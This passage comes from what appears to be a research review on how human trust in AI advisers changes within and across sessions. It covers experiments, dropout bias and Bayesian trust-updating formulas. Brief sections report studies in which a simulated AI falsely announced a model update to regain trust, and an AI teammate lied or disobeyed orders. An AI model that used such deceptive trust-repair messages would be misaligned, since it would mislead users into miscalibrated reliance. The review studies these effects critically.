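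The framework uses fuzzy rules, which allow a measurement to belong partly to two categories. A workload of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance, counts as 0.8 "high" and 0.2 "medium". One rule infers high trust from low stress, positive emotion and performance above 0.8. Another infers low trust from high workload or negative emotion. Further rules match explanations to the situation:

| Situation | Explanation |
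|---|---|
| High workload | Short summary |
| High stress | Early and calming |
| Unfamiliar task | Simple guidance that emphasises the goal |
| AI is hard to predict | Reasons for its actions |
| AI performs poorly | Correction, fallback or reassurance, with signs of confidence |
| User is disengaged | Visual or interactive |

In one example, a stressed operator of a rescue drone hears "Clear path detected. High certainty." Once she is calmer and more engaged, she gets detailed interactive maps.

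Fernando and colleagues have not tested this proposal with users and leave that to future work. The rules also do not separate workload from trust. An operator who is very busy but calm and cheerful, with an AI performing at 0.9, satisfies the rules for both high and low trust. In the drone example, Fernando and colleagues treat high heart-rate variability as a sign of trouble, whereas Sun and colleagues associate it with calm.

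A more serious problem is that the framework aims to increase trust. If the AI is performing poorly, the user's trust should usually fall, and reassurance could lead to over-reliance. Fernando and colleagues say that future versions need safeguards against miscalibrated trust. A newly formed team also has no time to collect the personal data on which most of the models above depend. *PPTP* (2025), a study of trust in robots, attributes the weak robustness of earlier models to their reliance on individual bodily responses.

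Several of the rules would be useful without any estimate of trust. For example, a system could shorten its explanations when it detected overload, and its designers would only have to show that it measured workload correctly.

### Consent and privacy at work

Lab volunteers agree to wear sensors for a few hours and can leave, but an employee may not feel free to refuse when her manager suggests it. Rindfuss and colleagues envisage operators wearing sensors throughout the workday, though they consider six at once unrealistic. They also acknowledge that the sensors can be uncomfortable and that operators would have to accept them.

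A radiologist can't consciously control her skin conductance the way she can control her answers on a questionnaire. Heart recordings can reveal a medical condition she didn't mean to disclose. If managers see estimates of her trust in the AI, they may treat her justified doubts as resistance to new technology.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Trust may not count as an emotion under this law, but Fernando and colleagues' framework explicitly estimates emotion, so an employer in the EU would probably need the safety exception to use it.

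Employers who use such sensors could process the signals on the device, delete the raw recordings, withhold individual estimates from managers, and let people switch the sensors off without losing access to the AI. They should collect no more data than they need. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, heart and skin sensors did not improve on gaze in distinguishing high trust from low trust, so an employer with the same purpose would have had no good reason to ask anyone to wear them.

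## Experiments that follow trust within one session

Changes in trust are easiest to observe within a single session, because someone who works on one task for an hour uses the same software throughout and has little time to forget what it did. Researchers can plant an error at a chosen moment, ask participants to rate their trust before and after it, and give explanations to only half of them.

Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, objected to studies that measured trust only once, at the end. They had 15 postgraduates and university staff label the passages of an interview transcript using AutoCoder, a machine-learning assistant. Participants labelled three passages by hand. AutoCoder then labelled the rest, and participants accepted or corrected its choices. One group also saw explanations showing the words and punctuation behind each label. The task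 took 60 to 90 minutes. Participants thought aloud throughout and at intervals rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted AutoCoder to help with the remaining passages.

The published curves show only four people, two from each group. In these curves, trust started low in both groups. With explanations, it peaked in the middle of the task and then fell back to where it began, while without them it declined. Holliday and colleagues chose these four because their spoken comments were the most illuminating, and describe them as representative of their groups. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

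Holliday and colleagues argue that a single questionnaire at the end would have led to the wrong conclusion that explanations had no effect. They may be right, but four hand-picked curves aren't enough to show it. The participants' comments are more informative. The two people with explanations lost trust because they saw mistakes ("it all started to go a little bit wrong"), while the two without them mostly complained that they couldn't work out what the program was doing. This difference may come partly from the method, because the instructions asked everyone to say why they thought the system was doing what it did, and people without explanations spent an hour trying to answer that with little information.

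### Sorting people by the shape of their trust

If half the users in a study raise their trust rating from 3 to 5 and the other half lower it from 5 to 3, the average stays at 4 even though everyone's trust changed. One way to detect such changes is to group people by how their trust changes over time. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, did this with 160 online workers who decided which news stories to share and which to report as fake. An AI built from four trained classifiers advised them. The researchers controlled its errors so that participants saw it get about two-thirds of the stories right. (They also describe one error after every three correct predictions, which would make it 75%.) Participants estimated the AI's accuracy a third of the way through, two-thirds of the way through, and at the end.

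| Pattern of the three estimates | Participants | Expected from random estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rose, then fell | 36.3% | 33% |
| Rose throughout | 23.6% | 17% |
| Fell throughout | 21.0% | 17% |
| Stayed the same | 10.8% | about 0% |
| Fell, then rose | 8.3% | 33% |

Mohseni and colleagues describe the largest group as people who trusted the AI too much at first and then corrected themselves. But three different numbers can come in six orders, and the second is the highest in two of them, so a third of people who moved the slider at random would show the same pattern. People could also fit this pattern without ever trusting the AI too much, since someone could estimate its accuracy at 40%, then 60%, then 50%, all below its real accuracy. The rarest pattern, in which people lost faith in the AI and then regained it, is better evidence that the estimates weren't random, because few people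 showed it.

Mohseni and colleagues used perceived accuracy as their measure of trust, and its pattern over the session differed between explanations (p = 0.033). Most people who saw a heatmap of the important words gave their highest estimate of accuracy in the middle of the session. Steady rises were more common among people who saw no explanation, or a chart of how much each supporting article had counted.

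Other researchers have sorted people by how well a mathematical model of trust fits their ratings. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) distinguishes three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust to the robot's performance, and their trust settles with experience. "Disbelievers" report low trust throughout, and "oscillators" report trust that swings widely. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators, with all three types present at every level of reliability. Constant low trust is easy to recognise without a model. The oscillators are harder to interpret because they are distinguished by how badly the model predicts their trust. Some of them may have been responding sensibly to something the model left out, such as how difficult each case looked.

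### Trust in the AI and confidence in oneself

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) followed 302 people who wrote an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Participants had 30 minutes to write at least 300 words and could ask the model for anything. Before sending each new prompt, they rated how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone.

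Trust generally rose while self-confidence fell. Both changes would raise the score on Lee and Moray's two-item measure. People whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly. Those whose confidence fell and then recovered asked for more review and feedback. Handing over the editing may lower writers' confidence, or losing confidence may lead them to hand over the editing.

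The rise in trust may look steeper than it was, because late ratings come only from people who kept returning to the model, and they may be the ones who liked it. It's also hard to say whether the extra trust was deserved, since an essay has no answer key. Finally, 19.2% of participants said that giving the ratings was distracting or made them more mindful of their choices.

### Twenty criminal cases

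When a task has a known answer, researchers can vary how much trust the AI deserves. Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology asked people to estimate the jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was either accurate or inaccurate throughout, and it explained its advice in either a human-like or a more abstract style. The group published two accounts, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) and *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (2024).

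The two articles report nearly identical findings. In both, people trusted the accurate AI more, their stated trust in it grew over the 20 cases, and reliance did not decline. The one apparent difference is that human-like explanations increased trust in the 2023 article and reliance in the 2024 article, in both cases only for the accurate AI. These may be the same result, because the 2023 article counts reliance as "behavioral trust". The designs match so closely that the second article probably extends the first, and counting them as independent confirmation would be a mistake. The 2024 article does include a replication, which gave comparable results.

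Designers would want an explanation style that increases reliance only on a good AI, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone used the explanations to tell good advice from bad, because each participant dealt with only one level of accuracy. People with the inaccurate AI may have stopped caring about the style of its explanations.

Kahr and colleagues also found that trust on earlier cases predicted trust on later ones, and that trust and reliance each predicted the other. A habit of giving high ratings could explain the first finding but not the second. A general openness to advice could explain the second, because more open people would give higher ratings and move further towards the AI's advice on every case. Comparing each person's ratings and decisions with their own averages would remove these stable differences.

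*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) varied when the AI made a mistake. The 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing the AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. People who have seen the AI do well for a while apparently keep following its advice even when they report trusting it less.

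*When Algorithms Err*, which reports two experiments on a predictive algorithm, also found that early errors do more harm, but the fall in reliance persisted. The timing of errors no longer mattered when users had more control over how to use the predictions. Such control may partly explain why reliance recovered in Kahr and colleagues' study, where participants made their own estimates first and could then revise them. Results from one session don't show whether a bad first impression lasts until the next.

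### Expectation violation as a mechanism

A user who gets no feedback can lose trust after a wrong output only if something about it seems wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors reduce trust by violating users' expectations. In 2022, they had 218 people rate six fictional applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm, then gave their own rating from 0 to 100. The researchers had set the scores themselves, using six graduate students' judgements as the correct answers. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. After each applicant, participants rated on five-point scales how much they had expected the score and how much they trusted the algorithm.

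A mediation analysis splits the effect of accuracy on trust into a part that runs through expectation violation and a part that doesn't:

total effect = (accuracy → violation) × (violation → trust) + direct effect

Accurate scores reduced expectation violation (how unexpected people found a score) by 0.62 points, and each additional point of violation went with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.45 points of extra trust, which accounts for all of the total effect of 0.44. With expectation violation included in the analysis, the direct effect of accuracy on trust was only −0.01.

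In the same analysis, expectation violation explained less of what people did. Their ratings were 12.3 points further from the wrong scores than from the accurate ones, and expectation violation accounted for only 5.3 of those points. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that anchoring, the pull of any number people have just seen, also played a part. But some of the gap is arithmetic, because a participant who ignored the algorithm and gave every applicant 60 would be close to the accurate scores and far from the wrong ones without having lost any trust. If participants had also rated each applicant before seeing the score, the researchers could have calculated the weight of advice instead.

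The mediation result also has weaknesses. Hunsicker and colleagues randomised the order of the accurate and wrong scores, but they couldn't randomise whether participants were surprised. Participants answered the questions about expectation and trust together, and someone who already distrusted the algorithm might call any score unexpected. The researchers had also preregistered a different chain, with the algorithm's perceived competence as the middle step, and changed it while writing the article. They give a reasonable theoretical argument for the new order, but they can't determine from the data which order is right.

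It is also unclear what the question measured when it asked people whether they agreed that "The algorithm returned a value that I expected." The wrong scores came three in a row, all too low. By the third, an observant participant would have expected a low score and still not have trusted it. The answers may therefore show whether the score matched the participant's opinion of the applicant, not their mental model of the algorithm. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to predict the algorithm's score before they see it, as in a simulation test.

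Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had raised or lowered each score. The charts for the wrong scores contained clues to the errors. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted heavily against them, although the CV showed that the grade was above average. Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that such contradictions would make the wrong scores more surprising, but people with charts were no more surprised than those without. They also felt that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5) and stayed closer to the wrong scores. With accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference.

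This last finding was exploratory and the effect was small, but it fits the earlier evidence that an explanation can persuade people without informing them. Stated trust was almost the same with and without charts, so a study that collected only trust ratings would have missed the harm. People were also too sceptical of good advice, departing from the accurate scores by almost 15 points on average, which would have made their decisions worse.

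### Losing trust and regaining it

Trust repair is an attempt by an AI or its designers to restore a user's trust after the AI has made mistakes. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared several ways of doing this. A simulated AI named shapes for 150 people and animals for another 150, and participants said whether they thought each name was right. Half of the items were familiar, such as rectangles and cats. The others were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, which participants judged correctly only about half the time. The AI was 80% accurate for the first ten items, 20% for the next ten, and 80% again for the last ten. Participants received no feedback and filled in a 12-item trust scale after each set of ten.

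Trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals when the AI got worse. People used the familiar items to decide how much to trust the AI about the unfamiliar ones. The odds that they would agree with it about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly as when it had not. This is sensible if the AI is about equally good at both, as it was here. But a radiologist who judged an AI's subtle findings by its success with obvious ones could make serious mistakes if the AI was worse at the subtle ones.

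Before the last ten items, four of the five groups each read a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that its model had been updated. The table gives each group's final trust relative to the group that got no message, calculated from the differences that Pareek and colleagues report.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
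| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Pareek and colleagues conclude that both the update and the apology restored trust effectively. The evidence for the apology is weaker, because it did reliably better than a denial but its advantage over no message was small enough to be due to chance. Some participants said that an AI has no feelings to apologise with. Some found the denial deceptive because they had just watched the AI get familiar things wrong.

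The AI was equally accurate in all five groups, so the differences came from the messages. Among participants told that the AI had been updated, trust ended higher than it had been after the first ten items, though there had been no update and the AI was no better than it had been then. These participants did see the AI improve after the announcement, but the experiment didn't test how long they would have kept trusting it if it had continued to fail. An unscrupulous company could use the most effective message without fixing anything, so researchers should judge a repair by whether trust ends up matching the AI's ability rather than by how much trust comes back.

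Two experiments with robots tested other ways to repair trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot broke the trust of 38 people and then explained itself to half of them. By the last rating, trust had almost returned to its earlier level among people who received the explanation (7.89), but had only partly recovered among the others (6.21). In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people rated their trust nine times over two construction tasks. After the robot failed and apologized with a sad face, 44% of the lost trust returned in the first task and 38% in the second. These percentages are averages across all participants, so they don't show how much trust would have returned without the apology. The first experiment's result is more convincing because it had a comparison group, despite the small sample.

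Whether an explanation repairs trust also depends on what the AI did. In *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that an explanation increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed a human's order but reduced trust in one that had lied, possibly because a good explanation can show that disobedience served the team, whereas explaining a lie confirms that the AI meant to deceive. In Lee and See's terms, such acts damage trust in the AI's purpose, which better performance may not restore. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* reports a related experiment in which a person secretly played the AI in a team of three. Unethical acts by this "AI" significantly affected almost every measure of trust over three missions.

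Repair helps only people who have noticed that something is wrong. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that compares a user's trust with a running estimate of how much trust the system deserves. At one point in a session, the estimate dropped to 0.49 while the user's trust stayed at 0.88. Over 144 recorded steps, users' trust mostly did not respond when the system got worse.

### What a single session cannot show

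Most of these sessions were short. Participants typically spent 14 minutes on Pareek and colleagues' experiment and 13 on Hunsicker and colleagues'. When trust recovers in such a study, it does so within minutes, and nobody knows whether the recovery would last until the next day. The errors also come much faster than they would at work. A radiologist is unlikely to see an AI's accuracy fall from 80% to 20% and recover within half an hour.

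Participants also have to keep using the AI. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the last ten items and so could notice that the AI had improved. At work, a person who loses trust in an optional tool can close it and never find out that it got better. Laboratory studies may therefore make trust look easier to recover than it is.

A single session also can't show whether a person's trust trajectory reflects stable traits or the circumstances of that day. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* treats the three types as something a person's traits might predict. But someone classed as an oscillator may have been tired or had an unusual run of cases. Researchers have to invite the same people back a week later to find out whether they are still oscillators.

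## Studies that follow the same users over several days

Researchers can invite people back after a night or a week to find out whether trust that fell in one session is still low in the next. They also find out who doesn't come back, and these dropouts can distort the results.

### Does a bad first session do lasting harm?

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 online workers searched for rental housing in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches. Each search listed several requirements, such as a maximum rent, and only one of the 12 houses shown met them all. Participants earned £0.25 for finding it. They could click through the houses themselves or ask a simulated "intelligent system" to suggest one. They could submit the suggestion immediately or check its details first.

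The suggestions in a session were either all correct or all wrong, and each of eight groups had a different sequence of good and bad sessions. Participants filled in Jian's 12-item trust scale after each session.

Averaged over the three sessions, trust was significantly higher in the group that received only good advice than in any group with one bad session. Whether the bad session came first, second or last made no significant difference. But among people with only one good session, those who had it first reported more trust than those who had it last, and their average did not differ significantly from that of people who had a bad first session and then two good ones.

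Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter across sessions. However, average trust over the sessions is higher when good advice comes early, even if first impressions have no special effect. Suppose trust starts at 4, and each session moves it halfway towards 6 if the advice is good or halfway towards 2 if it is bad. Over one good and one bad session, trust averages 4.25 if the good session comes first (5, then 3.5) and 3.75 if the bad session comes first (3, then 4.5).

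| Only good session | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Last | 3 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

In this example, every session affects trust equally. People who had the good session early still give ratings that average half a point higher, because some of their trust carries over into later sessions. By the end, however, they trust the system less than the other group. A fairer test would compare third-session ratings between people who had a bad first session followed by two good ones and people who had good advice in every session.

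Later accuracy restored at least some trust. In the group with a bad first session followed by two good ones, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third, although Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted that it would not recover. Trust fell significantly in all four groups where a bad session followed a good one.

The groups also differed in how they used the system:

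| Advice in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | Asked for advice, first search | Asked for advice, last search | Submitted the last suggestion, of those who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 77% | 69% | 89% |
| Right, right, wrong | 68% | 72% | 11% |
| Right, wrong, right | 79% | 58% | 93% |
| Wrong, right, right | 54% | 69% | 72% |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 62% | 54% | 21% |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 85% | 62% | 6% |
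| Wrong, wrong, right | 71% | 63% | 73% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 54% | 29% | 14% |

Participants had not yet seen any advice when they decided whether to ask for it on the first search, so the spread from 54% to 85% across groups is due to chance. With about 25 people per group, other differences of that size could also be due to chance.

The last column mostly reflects the quality of the advice at the time, since people could check a house before submitting it. First impressions may also have lasted, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. Among people who asked for the last suggestion when it was right, 29 of the 32 whose first session had been good submitted it, compared with 24 of the 33 whose first session had been bad (counts calculated from the published proportions).

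Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), adds a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, in which the AI's performance changed. Across her studies, Kahr concludes that some early experiences anchor people's behaviour and cause temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. She also found that people became more tolerant of errors as they got used to an AI, and warns that this may not always be appropriate. Tolerance is sensible when someone forgives one error after 200 good outputs, but may not be when they forgive every tenth output out of habit.

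Field evidence on first impressions is weaker. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen and Sadeh (2024) followed 51 drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash. A simple tool estimated hourly earnings from past averages and recommended when to work. Participants were to use it on seven days within two weeks. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the first day or two had affected their willingness to follow the schedule for the rest of the study. Final trust was higher among drivers whose first-day earnings had seemed at least as good as the estimate (3.85 against 3.36 out of 5), but the difference was not significant.

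### A single fault in the middle of the week

*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of one error after several days of good performance. On each of seven working days in 2021, 171 people studied a text about new technology and took a quiz on it. A supposed AI assistant called PLANT picked out the parts they needed to know, but the researchers had prepared its recommendations. For 82 participants, the recommendation on day four was faulty.

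About half the participants could open a short description of how PLANT worked. Those who were also in the faulty condition received a notice after the error saying that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was solved, and they could click for details. Each day, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 on questions such as how often PLANT performed as instructed.

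| Mean trust | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, explanations | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No fault, no explanations | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Fault on day 4, explanations | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Fault on day 4, no explanations | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

The clearest result is that the fault reduced trust. On day four, people who had seen it had an average trust score of 74.4, compared with 86.7 for the others. Almost four points of that gap already existed on day three, when PLANT had been equally accurate for everyone, so the fault itself lowered trust by about nine points. Explanations had no significant effect on trust on the first day, or during the week for people whose PLANT never failed.

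Zafari and colleagues predicted that trust would increase more with explanations. It rose 11.4 points with them and 3.9 without, a significant difference. They describe the faster recovery with explanations as a trend because the difference on day five was not significant (p = 0.19), but their data support the prediction better than they say. It's less clear that the explanation was responsible, because the notice that contained it also told people that the fault was fixed. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, announcing a model update was the most effective way to restore trust.

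The article's abstract also describes a trend for explanations to make the system seem more trustworthy even when people did not open them. The evidence for this comes largely from 18 interviews and a focus group, in which several people said they wanted explanations to be available even if they would not read them. This does not show that having the option made them trust the system more. In the ratings, people with a faultless PLANT scored about three points higher if they could open explanations, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing people who opened the explanations with people who didn't would not show whether explanations increased trust, since trusting people may see less need to open them.

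### When explanations become familiar

In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bernardo and Seva (2023) had 103 people identify species in 25 photographs a day for three days. An image-recognition AI suggested an answer and explained it, and participants could enter their own answer instead. After each photograph, they rated how useful the explanation was, how they felt and how much they trusted the AI.

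In a statistical model of these ratings, the coefficient linking usefulness to trust fell from 2.43 on the first day to 0.68 on the third, while the one linking emotions to trust hardly changed (1.66 and 1.81). In interviews, participants said they first studied the explanations to learn the AI's limits and later used them as a quick cue. They also finished about four minutes faster on the third day.

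Bernardo and Seva recommend that explanations for long-term use focus on their emotional effect. The experiment doesn't justify this advice. Every participant saw explanations, so the experiment can't measure how much trust the explanations produced on any day. The coefficients are correlations. An explanation that made people feel good could also raise their trust in a bad AI. The participants may have learned most of what the explanations could teach them, in which case new information would be more useful than a more pleasant presentation. The third-day scores were running averages that still included the first day's ratings, which would hide part of any change.

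### Rising trust without a better AI

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had the participant's survey answers, and a third started fresh each day.

With all three versions, people rated the model as more competent and more useful as the sessions went on, and said they were more willing to take its advice. Perceived competence rose by about 0.14 points per session, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. The third version could not have adapted to anyone, so repeated exposure is a more likely cause than personalisation. People did not find the responses more appropriate over time. As with Park and colleagues' essays, it is not known whether the higher ratings were deserved.

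After the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to take advice than people with the third version. Those whose model had access to their survey answers caught up over the following days, so a single-day study would have misrepresented this effect of personalisation.

Rises and falls in individual users' trust can also cancel out in the average over several days. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students before a lecture on GitHub Copilot, after the lecture, and after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large program. Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5, and neither increase was statistically significant. After the project, 39% of the students said their trust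 had risen during the project and 37% said it had fallen. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen during the lecture, 17 reported a further rise during the project and 14 reported a fall.

Shah and colleagues say that trust increased on average, but the significant increases were on narrower statements. The largest was in students' feeling that they understood Copilot well enough to know what it would do next, which rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the lecture. The researchers did not test whether students could predict this. After the project, students agreed more that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's, though more than a third also wrote that it needed a competent programmer to do what it couldn't.

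In field studies, it is even harder to tell what raised people's trust. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of a language-model tool in Kenyan clinics, reports that sceptical clinicians came to trust the tool, but during the same period they also had further training, support from colleagues and an easier-to-use version of it.

### People who stop taking part

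Zafari and colleagues ran a seven-week pilot, but only 13 of its 75 participants finished, so the researchers shortened the main study to seven days and changed how they paid participants. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' study, 203 of the 255 participants completed all three sessions.

Dropout is a serious problem if people leave because they have lost trust. Suppose four radiologists rate an AI once a week, and two of them give up on it after the second week:

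| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Radiologist B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Radiologist C | 4 | 3 | – |
| Radiologist D | 3 | 2 | – |
| Average of available ratings | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

No user's trust rose, but the average is one point higher at the end than at the start because users with lower trust dropped out. Analysing only the two users who finished gives an average of 5.5 every week, which hides the others' loss of trust.

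Dropout may have affected the trust ratings in Chen and Sadeh's study of four ways to display estimated earnings, which only 33 of the 51 drivers finished. The two displays that kept more drivers had lower average trust, perhaps because distrustful users of the other two left instead of giving low ratings. Dropout can't fully explain the difference, since the other two displays already had higher trust on the first day, when dropout was still similar. Chen and Sadeh also counted a missed survey as a drop in reliance. This keeps drivers who leave in the analysis, but it treats a driver who was ill as one who had given up on the tool.

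Akbulut and colleagues lost fewer than 10% of the people who completed the first session, and dropout did not differ significantly between versions of the model, which makes their comparison of the versions more credible. They analysed only people who finished, so the rise in perceived competence was not caused by unhappy users leaving, but the finding may not apply to the people who left.

To reduce the problem of dropout, researchers can ask people who quit for a final rating and their reason for quitting. Paying a bonus for completing the surveys also helps, as long as people can earn it without using the AI. A bonus for continued use would keep people working with a tool they would otherwise abandon.

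### Practice and unequal use

People also get better at the task. In the study by Tolmeijer and colleagues, participants found the right house in 78% of searches in the first session, 66% in the second and 92% in the third, although half of the groups received good advice in each session. Practice probably explains some of the improvement in the third session.

Users need less help as they become more skilled. Suppose a radiologist finds six of ten nodules on her own in the first week and eight in the third, while the AI always finds nine. The AI's advantage has shrunk from three nodules to one, so she may consult it less even if she trusts it as much as before. Practice may explain why even the group that always received good advice asked for it slightly less often by the end.

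People who complete the same number of sessions can still have different amounts of experience with a system. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' study, 26 people never asked for advice. The researchers left them out of the trust analysis, which is reasonable because they had no experience of the system to rate. But the degrees of freedom in the main test correspond to 154 people, 21 fewer than should remain after this exclusion. If those 21 were missing because they had stopped asking for advice, the analysis left out some of the people most likely to have lost trust. Researchers should record how many outputs each person has seen and how many of those were wrong, as well as the number of days.

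### Changes within a person and differences between people

Unequal use can also make a harmful experience look beneficial. Suppose two radiologists each rate their trust in an AI on a quiet day and a busy day:

| | X-rays read with the AI | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, quiet day | 2 | 4 |
| Ana, busy day | 6 | 3 |
| Ben, quiet day | 10 | 7 |
| Ben, busy day | 14 | 6 |

If researchers treat the four ratings as unrelated, trust appears to rise by one point for every four extra X-rays. But each radiologist trusts the AI one point less on the day with four extra X-rays, perhaps because they see more of its mistakes. The overall trend is positive only because Ben both uses the AI more and trusts it more than Ana does. A hospital that encouraged heavier use to build trust could therefore reduce it.

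A mixed-effects model can separate the two patterns. It is the same kind of model as the mixed model for decisions described earlier, with terms for change over time:

trust = baseline + person's offset + (average trend + person's own trend) × day + a × (use that day − person's usual use) + b × person's usual use + noise

The person's offset, called a random intercept, lets Ben start with higher trust than Ana. The person's own trend, called a random slope, lets one user's trust rise while another's falls. The coefficient *a* describes how trust changes when someone uses the AI more than usual, and *b* describes how trust differs between heavy and light users. In the example, *a* is −0.25 points per X-ray and *b* is about +0.38. Even with random intercepts, a model that included only the number of X-rays would produce a single estimate that mixed the two effects.

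Akbulut and colleagues included random intercepts and, where possible, random slopes. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of an AI companion, also gave each person a separate offset for each day, because a person's ratings on a bad day are all likely to be low.

A mixed model can also use the ratings of people who dropped out. In the example with four radiologists, it would account for C's and D's falling trust before they left, but not for an error that D saw after her last rating and that made her quit. The model also does not show what causes a change within a person. Ana may trust the AI less on busy days because she sees more errors, or because she is tired.

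Even a good statistical model needs enough measurements to detect a curved pattern. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed users for four weeks because earlier research suggested that such patterns take at least that long to appear. In a five-day study, a user whose trust levels off in the second week looks the same as one whose trust keeps rising.

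## Mathematical models of how trust changes

A mixed-effects model can show that a radiologist's trust in an AI fell over a month, but it doesn't specify how her trust changes after each of the AI's successes and failures. With a rule for these changes, researchers could estimate her trust between surveys or predict how long it would take to recover after she saw a bad error. The simplest rule counts the AI's successes and failures.

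### Counting successes and failures

Suppose a radiologist starts out believing that an AI is right 70% of the time. She holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its outputs, seven of them correct. She then sees eight correct outputs and two wrong ones. Adding the imagined outputs to the real ones gives 15 correct out of 20, so her new belief is 75%. In general:

belief = (S × p0 + c) / (S + c + f)

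Here p0 is the starting belief, S is its weight (the number of imagined outputs), c is the number of successes and f is the number of failures. One more failure lowers her belief to 15/21, or about 71%.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Let q be the AI's true success rate, which she doesn't know. Her starting opinion is a Beta distribution, a curve whose height at each q from 0 to 1 is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1). The average of this curve is a / (a + b), so setting a = S × p0 = 7 and b = S × (1 − p0) = 3 gives her starting belief of 0.7. For a given q, the probability of a particular run of c successes and f failures is q^c × (1−q)^f. Multiplying the two expressions, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another Beta curve, with a + c in place of a and b + f in place of b. Its average is the formula above.

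The last failure lowered her belief by 3.6 percentage points. If it had been the first output she saw, it would have lowered it by 6.4 points, from 7/10 to 7/11. Her belief therefore becomes steadier with experience, but the order of successes and failures does not affect its final value.

Researchers can ask for p0 directly. To find S, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. The radiologist should answer 8/11 (73%) and 7/11 (64%). The gap between the two answers is always 1 / (S + 1), which here is 1/11, so S is 10.

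Strictly, the formula describes a belief about performance, which is one basis for trust in Lee and See's account, but many modellers apply similar rules to trust ratings.

### Unequal weights and forgetting

A failure often affects people's trust more than a success does. Guo and Yang's model, in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore gives successes and failures separate weights. If the radiologist counts each failure twice, her trust after eight successes and two failures is 15/22, or 68%, and one more failure lowers it to 15/24, or 62.5%.

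With these weights, more experience would never bring her belief up to the AI's real accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, nine successes count as nine and one failure as two, so her belief settles at 9/11, or 82%. This would be a mistake if she were estimating accuracy, but it could be reasonable for a trust rating, which may also reflect how much harm a failure does.

Forgetting is another common addition. Each time the user sees a new output, the model multiplies its counts of earlier successes and failures by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.9, so their order matters. Without forgetting, eight successes and two failures give 75% in any order, but with it they give 77% if the failures came first and 70% if they came last.

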